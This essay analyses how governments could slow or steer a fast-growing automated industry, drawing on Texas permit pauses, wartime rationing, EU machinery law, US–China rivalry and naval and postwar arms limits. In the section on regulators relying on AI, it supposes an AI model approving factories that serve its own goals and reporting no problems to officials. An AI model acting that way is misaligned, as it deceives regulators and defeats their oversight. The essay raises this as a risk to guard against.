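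In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Campaign groups noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through. The agency said it suspended those permits, then shut down its entire automated filing system and had staff review applications on paper.

Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centres on hold until legislators passed stricter laws. The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, before the full audit was due on 10 December. One of the first permits appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended.

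Texas officials could act within a day because companies needed something the officials controlled. Steering took longer. By September, nearly four months after the order, ERCOT had provisionally put 204 projects in its top tier and excluded 373 others from its first planning study, but it still hadn't published its findings. An industry that doubled every year and escaped the pause would have grown by about a quarter in that time. The politics were also unusually favourable, since many Texans in both parties disliked data centres. People might be slower to support a pause on factories that were making them rich.

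### Where a government could intervene

A new factory needs land, a building, power, machines and money, and a government could restrict any of these. How soon growth stops depends on which one it restricts, because plants already under construction would still open after a freeze on new ones. If plants take a year to build and industry doubles every year, industry would double once more after a freeze on building permits before growth stopped. A freeze on power connections would take effect sooner, but it would leave finished plants idle.

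The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Instrument | What it could slow | Who could evade it | Goods people would forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building permits | New sites, once those under construction have opened | Owners who fit more machines into existing buildings | Many, since it also blocks useful plants |
| Grid connections | Finished plants that need public power | Plants with their own generators | Many, since finished plants stand idle |
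| Licences for fully automated plants | The switch to plants without workers | Firms that keep a few token workers | Some, since human labour costs more |
| Cap on yearly growth | All industry | Firms that hide capacity | Few at first, very many later |
| Tax on robots | The replacement of workers, slightly | Firms whose machines don't legally count as robots | Few |
| Tax on reinvestment | All industry, if the rate is high | Firms that record new plant as repairs | Few at first, many later |
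| Control of scarce parts | The first few years of growth | Smugglers, and designers who avoid the part | Some, including robots for hospitals and homes |
| Public ownership stakes | Whatever the government can outvote | Firms the government has no stake in | Few, unless the government manages badly |
| Liability for harm | Dangerous plants | Firms too poor to pay damages | Few |

A licence for fully automated plants would be hard to define. Shenyang Machine Tool's night shift has one inspector watching screens, so a rule that covered only plants with no people would miss it. Licensing plants by what they can build would make more sense, with stricter conditions for those that make machine tools or robots.

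Binder finds that the robots and chips needed to replace workers would be only a small fraction of an automated economy's output, so even a tax that doubled their price would probably slow growth only slightly.

Taxing reinvestment works better. In the earlier example with a steelworks and a machine shop, industry grew at a rate of 0.70 a year when it kept all its new machines. If the government took 30% of them for public use, the rate would fall to 0.46 and the doubling time would rise from one year to a year and a half. The government would have to take 84% to bring growth down to 3% a year. Ordinary tax rates would slow such an industry but not come close to stopping it, and they wouldn't slow it at all if the government spent the money on its own factories.

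A cap would have to apply to the country's total industrial growth, because investors could get around a cap on each company by founding more companies. The government could auction a fixed number of expansion permits each year and let companies decide which plants were worth building. Enforcing the cap would require a reliable measure of capacity, which would be hard to get.

Controlling scarce parts is most useful early on. Precision gearboxes are scarce enough today that a government could limit robot production by overseeing a handful of suppliers. That advantage would shrink as new gear plants opened.

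Public ownership would give citizens an income and a vote on expansion. But a government that relied on the dividends would forgo income every time it refused a new plant, so it might become a worse regulator. Liability has a different weakness, because courts act only after the harm. If a lawsuit took three years, a company that doubled every year would be eight times as large by the verdict. Requiring insurance would add an earlier check, because a plant could not open until an insurer agreed to cover it.

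### Rationing metal in the Second World War

American officials have already tried to steer industry that was growing almost this fast. US munitions output rose 1.78-fold between 1942 and 1943 (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*), which is a doubling time of about 14 months. The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt set up in January 1942, was in charge and could requisition property and force any producer to accept war orders. One of its first orders ended civilian car production, and the last car left the line on 10 February 1942 (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*).

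Deciding who got scarce metal was harder. At first, officials rated contracts by importance, and manufacturers had to complete the higher-rated ones first. But officials gave the top rating, A-1, to nearly everything, and contractors passed it on to their suppliers until it meant very little. The government then added higher ratings, up to AAA. A second scheme required manufacturers to apply to the Board for materials, which created more work than its staff could handle.

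The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) allowed officials to add other materials later. It worked like this:

1. Manufacturers listed how much of each metal one unit of their product required. Main contractors added up these lists and sent them to the government agency buying the goods, such as the Navy.
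2. Each agency told the Board how much metal it needed in total.
3. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
4. The agencies cut their programmes to fit, then divided their allotments among their main contractors.
5. The contractors passed on allotment numbers, which were in effect ration tickets, with their orders to suppliers. The numbers eventually reached the mills, which supplied the metal.
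6. The mills reported their shipments to the Board.

Cheats faced up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. In one quarter, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted them 16.9 million.

Historians disagree about how much the plan achieved. Gropman says it worked well as a way to control what factories built and when, although it took many thousands of people. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that it came too late to explain the wartime boom. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Many ration tickets also went unused, which suggests that metal was no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff have the better case on output, because they use monthly figures while earlier historians compared whole years. Their evidence shows that wartime industry had mostly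 stopped needing rationing by then, but it doesn't show that rationing can't direct industry.

The most useful lesson for a faster-growing industry is how long it took to put the plan in place. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a banker, designed it in six weeks, according to TIME. It then took another eight months to become compulsory. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think a shortage of experienced staff may explain the delay.

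The Board had advantages that would be missing in an industrial explosion. The government was buying the weapons, so it could shape production by changing its orders, but an automated industry would be its own main customer. Wartime metal also passed between separate companies, so officials could check the sale at each step. If one company owned the mine, the steelworks and the machine shop, it could use its own steel without placing an order that anyone could refuse.

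The Board was also trying to increase production, which most manufacturers wanted. Holding back profitable growth would be much less popular. And Congress had given the president wartime powers. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such authority, the Supreme Court stopped him within two months.

If industry doubled every year, it would grow by 19% between quarterly allotments, so they might still be frequent enough. If it doubled every two months, it would grow 2.8-fold between allotments. AI could do the paperwork that occupied so many people in 1943. The allotment number is the most promising part to copy, because it tied metal to a purpose. Officials could use it to give plenty of steel to housing and hospitals and very little to new steelworks.

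### What robot law covers now

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It sets health and safety rules that machines must meet before anyone sells them or puts them into service, and covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Some high-risk machines need an outside assessment, but manufacturers can assess lower-risk ones themselves (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

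Regulation 2026/1744 exempted machinery from the AI Act's main duties. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2028. Until then, AI that performs a safety function in a robot has to meet the general safety rules but not the detailed duties for high-risk AI.

For high-risk AI covered by the AI Act, a company that has sold one unit of a product before the Act's duties begin can generally keep selling identical units without meeting those duties. That exemption is reasonable for ordinary products, but if the Commission extended it to machinery, robots could build a billion copies of a robot design on sale in July 2028 without a new check.

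The US has no federal law specifically for industrial robots. The federal workplace safety agency relies on general rules, such as those on guarding dangerous machinery, and on employers' duty to protect their workers. A plant with no workers would largely fall outside these rules, though environmental laws and building codes would still apply. China also relies mainly on general workplace safety law and technical standards, while its government promotes robots. In 2023 its industry ministry set a goal of mass-producing humanoid robots by 2025.

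None of these laws limits how many approved machines a company may build, or treats a factory that builds factories differently from any other. Other countries probably have no such rule either, since no self-expanding industry exists. The closest existing rule may be China's control of steel capacity. Rules from 2021 generally required steelmakers to close at least 1.25 tonnes of old capacity for each tonne they added, and at least 1.5 tonnes in the most polluted regions. The rules were meant to reduce a glut and clean the air, but a government could write the same kind of rule for robot plants.

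### Limits that take effect automatically

Lawmakers could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance what happens when industry reaches a certain size. Rules like this already exist. The AI Act presumes that an AI model needs extra oversight once its training uses more than a set amount of computing. A 2025 Texas law makes large electricity users accept being cut off in a grid emergency, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

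The trigger has to come well before the limit, because industry keeps growing while officials measure it and act. If this takes D months and industry doubles every T months, then

trigger = limit / 2^(D/T)

Suppose a country wants to keep its industry below eight times its present size, but needs three months to measure capacity and another six to stop growth. If industry doubles every year, the country should start this nine-month process when industry reaches 4.8 times its present size. If industry doubles every six months, the process should start at 2.8 times. If it doubles every two months, the process would have to start at about a third of the present size, so the country would already be too late.

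A trigger can also fail because lawmakers change their minds. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties took effect six days before they were due to begin. Companies facing a limit on growth would have far more money at stake, so they would presumably lobby much harder.

A government could slow industry more easily if permission to expand expired automatically. A law could allow industry to double once and then require a new vote before it doubled again. If the legislature were slow or divided, growth would pause, whereas under ordinary law it would continue. However, a small group of legislators could block useful factories to win concessions on unrelated issues.

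### Regulators who rely on AI

AI could help regulators keep up. It could compare an application with thousands of pages of rules in minutes and look for inconsistencies in a company's records. It could also draft new standards, which were one cause of the AI Act's delay. But it couldn't speed up elections, and people would still need time to read a proposal and object to it.

Oversight would then depend on the systems it was meant to oversee. If the same AI model designed factories and reviewed them, it might approve its own mistakes. If its goals differed from people's, it could approve factories that served its own goals and report no problems to officials. A regulator could also become dependent on a company it regulates if that company supplied the AI.

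A government's order to stop can fail even when the software involved is simple. In Texas, permits kept going through after the governor had ordered a halt, and people outside the agency noticed. Officials regained control by going back to paper, which was possible because staff could still do the work by hand. They probably couldn't have done that with a million applications.

Using a mix of AI systems and rechecking samples of their decisions would help governments, as it would help companies. Governments could also run the AI on their own computers and keep enough trained staff to stop new construction without the AI's help, even if those staff could never review every plant.

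### What slower growth would cost

Slowing industry could do great harm if it kept people poor or sick for longer. Binder estimates that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone on Earth could have the living standard of a wealthy American, which requires at least a tenfold rise in output. A tenfold rise would take 3.3 years if output doubled every year, but 12.6 years if growth were capped at 20% a year, a delay of more than nine years.

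Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that are rare in rich countries. If a tenfold increase in output would end these deaths, and nothing else would, about 45 million children would die because of the cap, equal to roughly 0.5% of the world's population. The cap would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about half a percentage point. If fast growth would prevent deaths at every age, including those from old age, the threshold would be closer to seven percentage points. So the case for slowing down depends heavily on how dangerous fast growth is and on whether governments would use the extra time to make it safer.

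The child-death figure probably overstates the harm of slowing industry, because vaccines, clean water and basic medicine are cheap, and rich countries could pay for them without ten times as much industry. A cap on factories also needn't slow medical research. However, rich countries could pay for much of this aid now but don't, and they might be more generous if they were ten times richer.

How much people lose when a government slows growth also depends on the method it uses. In the example with the steelworks and the machine shop, suppose people get 20% of what industry makes. Industry then grows by 0.54 a year. If the government raised their share to 62.5%, growth would fall to 0.20 a year. Their larger share would leave people better off for about the first three years, but after ten years they would be getting only about a tenth of what faster growth would have given them. Freezing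 permits or power connections doesn't provide this early gain. Of the instruments above, taxes on reinvestment and metal rationing could do the most to help poor and sick people while slowing growth, though a country that used them would still end up with less industry than rivals that kept reinvesting.

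## Would rivalry between states defeat restraint?

Rivalry would probably defeat restraint by one country alone, because a rival that kept doubling its industry every year would quadruple it in two years. An agreement between the US and China would have a better chance, since most other countries would need years and imported parts to catch up. By December 2026, the two governments had talked about AI accidents and military decisions but announced nothing about limiting factories.

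### Why restraint could be unstable

Binder argues that a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's output, and that it could switch its factories to making weapons, from artillery shells to drones, without needing defence workers. If the US alone gave up automated industry, China would soon be far ahead. If both gave it up, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI, and Binder says at least one would choose to automate.

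Rivalry could defeat restraint even if nobody wanted a war. Two governments might both prefer slow growth, but each would fear being the only one to slow down. If neither could see what the other was building, both would have reason to keep going.

The fourfold figure applies only once both economies are doubling every year. The first doubling would probably take four years or more, so after two years the leader's total output would be less than 1.4 times its starting level, although its machinery industry would have grown much more. The eventual gap also depends on each country's starting size. China's manufacturing output is about 1.7 times America's, so a two-year American lead would eventually make US industry a little over twice as large as China's, while a two-year Chinese lead would make China's nearly seven times as large as America's.

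If both countries kept doubling every year, the ratio between them would stay the same. Once the leader ran out of land or energy, the follower could catch up two years later.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead keeps widening only if the larger economy also grows faster. Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He expects growth to keep accelerating after full automation. In his example, a country's output follows

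Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, the first reaches 99% after growing about 200-fold, while the second has only tripled.

Physical limits might stop the leader before then. Covering all the land in the US with Binder's solar film would supply only about 115 times the energy the country uses now. To grow 200-fold at today's energy efficiency, the US would need nuclear power, or solar power collected at sea, in other countries or in space. Davidson thinks a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources, but he isn't sure that a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of them.

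Trade is another obstacle because the US produces only about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half. He thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The analogy is weak because Britain started from a far smaller share. But a bloc could meet the condition more easily, since the US and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

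### Imported parts and copying

No country makes everything a growing industry needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third, and he thinks a government might accept this in return for later dominance. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. That assumes the country could quickly replace whatever it used to import, which seems optimistic for the Dutch lithography machines that print advanced chips. Dependence on imports would therefore restrain a leader most in the early years, before it had built these industries itself.

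Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that followers can copy the leader. They can reproduce a discovery more cheaply than the leader can make it, and they can buy a robot and take it apart. He also expects most manufacturing to happen outside the US even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, American AI might show German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. Preventing this would take a large government effort, since American companies would be competing to sell their AI abroad.

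A commenter in the forum thread *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become rarer once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That is a good point about software, but an engineer could still open up an imported gearbox and see how it was made. The commenter also thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade, which is a lot for a small nation to count on.

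In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, the follower closed the gap by copying the leader. In others, the leader earned more from using AI, spent the money on more hardware and pulled further ahead, even without AI that improved itself. Followers did much better if they responded while the gap was small. This makes restraint harder, because a government that waits to find out whether a rival's lead is temporary may respond too late. The model assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, so it leaves out one of the main reasons a country might want to go slowly.

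### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

Davidson and MacAskill suggest in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage. They ask whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

Authoritarian governments plausibly have an advantage because they can take land, override local objections and hold down consumption. Suppose one country reinvests 80% of its net output and its rival 50%. At Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, the first would double every 1.5 years and the second every 2.3 years. If they started at the same size, the first would be nearly six times as large as the second after ten years.

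Democracies have made similar sacrifices in wartime, as the US did when it stopped making civilian cars. The authoritarian advantage is therefore probably greatest in peacetime, when democratic governments find it hardest to ask voters to give up consumption or a say over new factories. Authoritarian governments can also waste what they reinvest, as China did in the late 1950s when it had villagers smelt iron in backyard furnaces and much of the iron was useless.

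The podcast also raises the idea that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, but much of that growth came from better technology. A country that simply built twice as many of the same factories would have more weapons, but they would be no more advanced.

### How far ahead is China in robots?

China has a large lead in making and installing robots. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If annual installations doubled every year in the US and stayed flat in China, the US would catch up in just over three years. Chinese companies also make nearly all humanoids and most rare-earth magnets.

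The US is ahead in AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the most advanced one China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks China's own chipmakers are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying that American policy is working. On 16 November 2026, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in other countries' data centres. Japan and Germany, both American allies, make many of the world's best industrial robots and machine tools.

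Each side therefore controls things the other needs, which could help them enforce an agreement while that remains true. This dependence also makes it harder for production to move to a willing country. If the US and China froze their industry, a country with 1% as much would need more than six years of yearly doubling to match them, after a slow start. At first it would also need gears, chips and machine tools from countries that had agreed to stop. Smugglers would supply some of these, but probably not enough for the fastest growth. Binder's argument about willing countries is therefore much stronger against restraint by one country alone than against an agreement among the main producers.

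### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion by a country with a much larger economy, as North Korea's government seems to believe. China has roughly 600 warheads, so even if an enemy could shoot down 99% of them, six would get through. Deterrence therefore weakens the case for building as many factories as a rival.

A state with an industrial lead might eventually build much better missile defences. In a podcast described in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Davidson discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. SpaceX could give the US about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and the planned Golden Dome defence system would use interceptors in space. Rivals could respond by jamming the interceptors, attacking launch sites or blinding satellites with lasers. Parrack expects the US to build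 the capability but hold back from using it.

If a state expected a rival's defence to stop its nuclear weapons from working as a deterrent, it might build many more of them or attack before the defence was ready. Nuclear weapons support restraint only while each side believes that its own would survive an attack and reach their targets.

### Could the leader afford to slow down?

A country with four times its rival's industry could stop growing for two years before a rival that doubled yearly caught up. If it instead slowed to one doubling every two years, the rival would need four years to catch up. The country could use that time to test whether its AI systems were safe, or to negotiate. But it would need to know how large the rival's industry was, and its own companies would have to accept falling behind.

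Officials might also prefer to keep the lead. Bessent argues that American AI labs need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that reasoning, a larger lead is always better, so there is never a good time to slow down.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival powers have sometimes agreed to stop building weapons. In 1922 the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The US and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers and stopped most battleship construction for ten years. The countries scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

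The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments told each other when they began or finished a ship and how large it was, and naval attachés and journalists could watch the shipyards. This worked fairly well for battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. It worked less well for cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each without capping their number. Countries competed to build them, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a tenth.

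Many Japanese naval officers resented having a lower limit than the US and Britain. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

A cap on general industry would be much harder to keep than the cap on battleships. Battleships were expensive and had no civilian use, so the treaty saved governments money, whereas a cap on factories would leave people with fewer houses, less medicine and lower incomes. Factories are also harder to classify than warships. Battleships took longer to build than the treaty's two-year notice period, so other countries could respond before Japan's new ones were ready. An industry that doubled every year would quadruple in those two years, so other countries might not be able to respond in time.

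### Allied limits on German industry

After the Second World War, the Allies tried to cap all of Germany's industry. Their plan of March 1946 aimed to cut it to about half its 1938 level. The plan limited steel production to 5.8 million tons a year, roughly a quarter of pre-war output, and let Germany keep only 11.4% of its machine-tool capacity. It banned some products, including ocean-going ships. The Allies also dismantled plants and shipped the equipment abroad as reparations.

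Checking compliance was comparatively easy because Allied troops occupied Germany. Military governments controlled permits and supplies. In 1949 the Western powers created a board to inspect West German industry and an authority to divide the Ruhr's coal and steel between domestic use and export.

The limits eroded because the countries enforcing them wanted German goods. Western Europe needed coal and steel to rebuild, the US was paying to feed Germans, and the Cold War made West Germany a useful ally. The Western Allies had raised the steel limit to about 11 million tons by 1949. West German mills passed it the next year, as the Korean War increased demand. In 1952 the European Coal and Steel Community replaced the remaining steel limits. It put the coal and steel industries of West Germany, France and four other countries under a shared authority.

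The victors imposed this cap on a defeated country, and it still lasted only about six years. If full access for inspectors couldn't preserve the cap once its enforcers wanted more steel, inspections alone wouldn't preserve a limit on robot factories either. The shared authority did better, perhaps because every member gained from it.

### What an agreement could contain

The simplest agreement would limit every country to the same growth rate. Suppose the US and China each agreed to double their industry no more than once every three years. If one cheated and doubled yearly, it would gain a 1.6-fold advantage in one year and a twofold advantage in 18 months. Each side would have to detect cheating and respond within about that time, so the agreement would need mutual inspection from the start.

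Equal growth rates would also preserve China's present lead in robots, so American negotiators might reject them for the same reason that Japanese officers resented the naval ratio. A limit based on population would let China build four times as much as the US, and India slightly more than China. Countries would probably argue longer about the starting shares than about the growth rate.

Joint ownership would give several governments a vote on each expansion and a share of the proceeds. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement based on Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The US initially held 61% of it, and other countries joined because they got access to the satellites. The proposal is about AGI, but factories are at least as easy to own jointly as satellites.

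Countries left behind would need a reason not to start their own expansion, and a share of the leaders' output could provide one. If the leaders' industry grew 100-fold, 5% of its output would be worth five times what that industry produces today. Giving up 5% of net output would lengthen a doubling time of 14 months by less than a month. But once the countries left behind were far weaker, they would have no way to make the leaders keep paying. Owning plants within their own borders would protect them better than a promise of future payments.

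None of the published proposals comes close to a full agreement of this kind. *AI 2040* proposes that the US and China delay superintelligence but not industrial growth. Parrack and Davidson discuss a "grand bargain" between the two countries, but their subject is how the balance of power in space might shape it.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue shortly before a September summit in Washington. After the summit, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November at the latest (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control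 (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Mint).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

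The two militaries have made slow progress on narrower matters. They held working groups in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, and were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

AI companies have also called for restraint. In September, Amodei urged the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. He later proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese AI figures rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen, said "Development is paramount," although the panel supported cooperation on safety. The Free Press Journal's report on the forum, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, adds that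 the status of the US–China dialogue was unclear and that its lead officials didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

Neither the dialogue, as the governments describe it, nor the companies' calls would limit robots, factories or power plants. Slower AI development could delay full automation, but it wouldn't restrict how fast industry grew afterwards. American policy on physical industry is closer to the competition Binder predicts. When Trump announced the joint guardrails, he also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, because otherwise other countries would get them. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI, for "super intelligence", is his term for AI.
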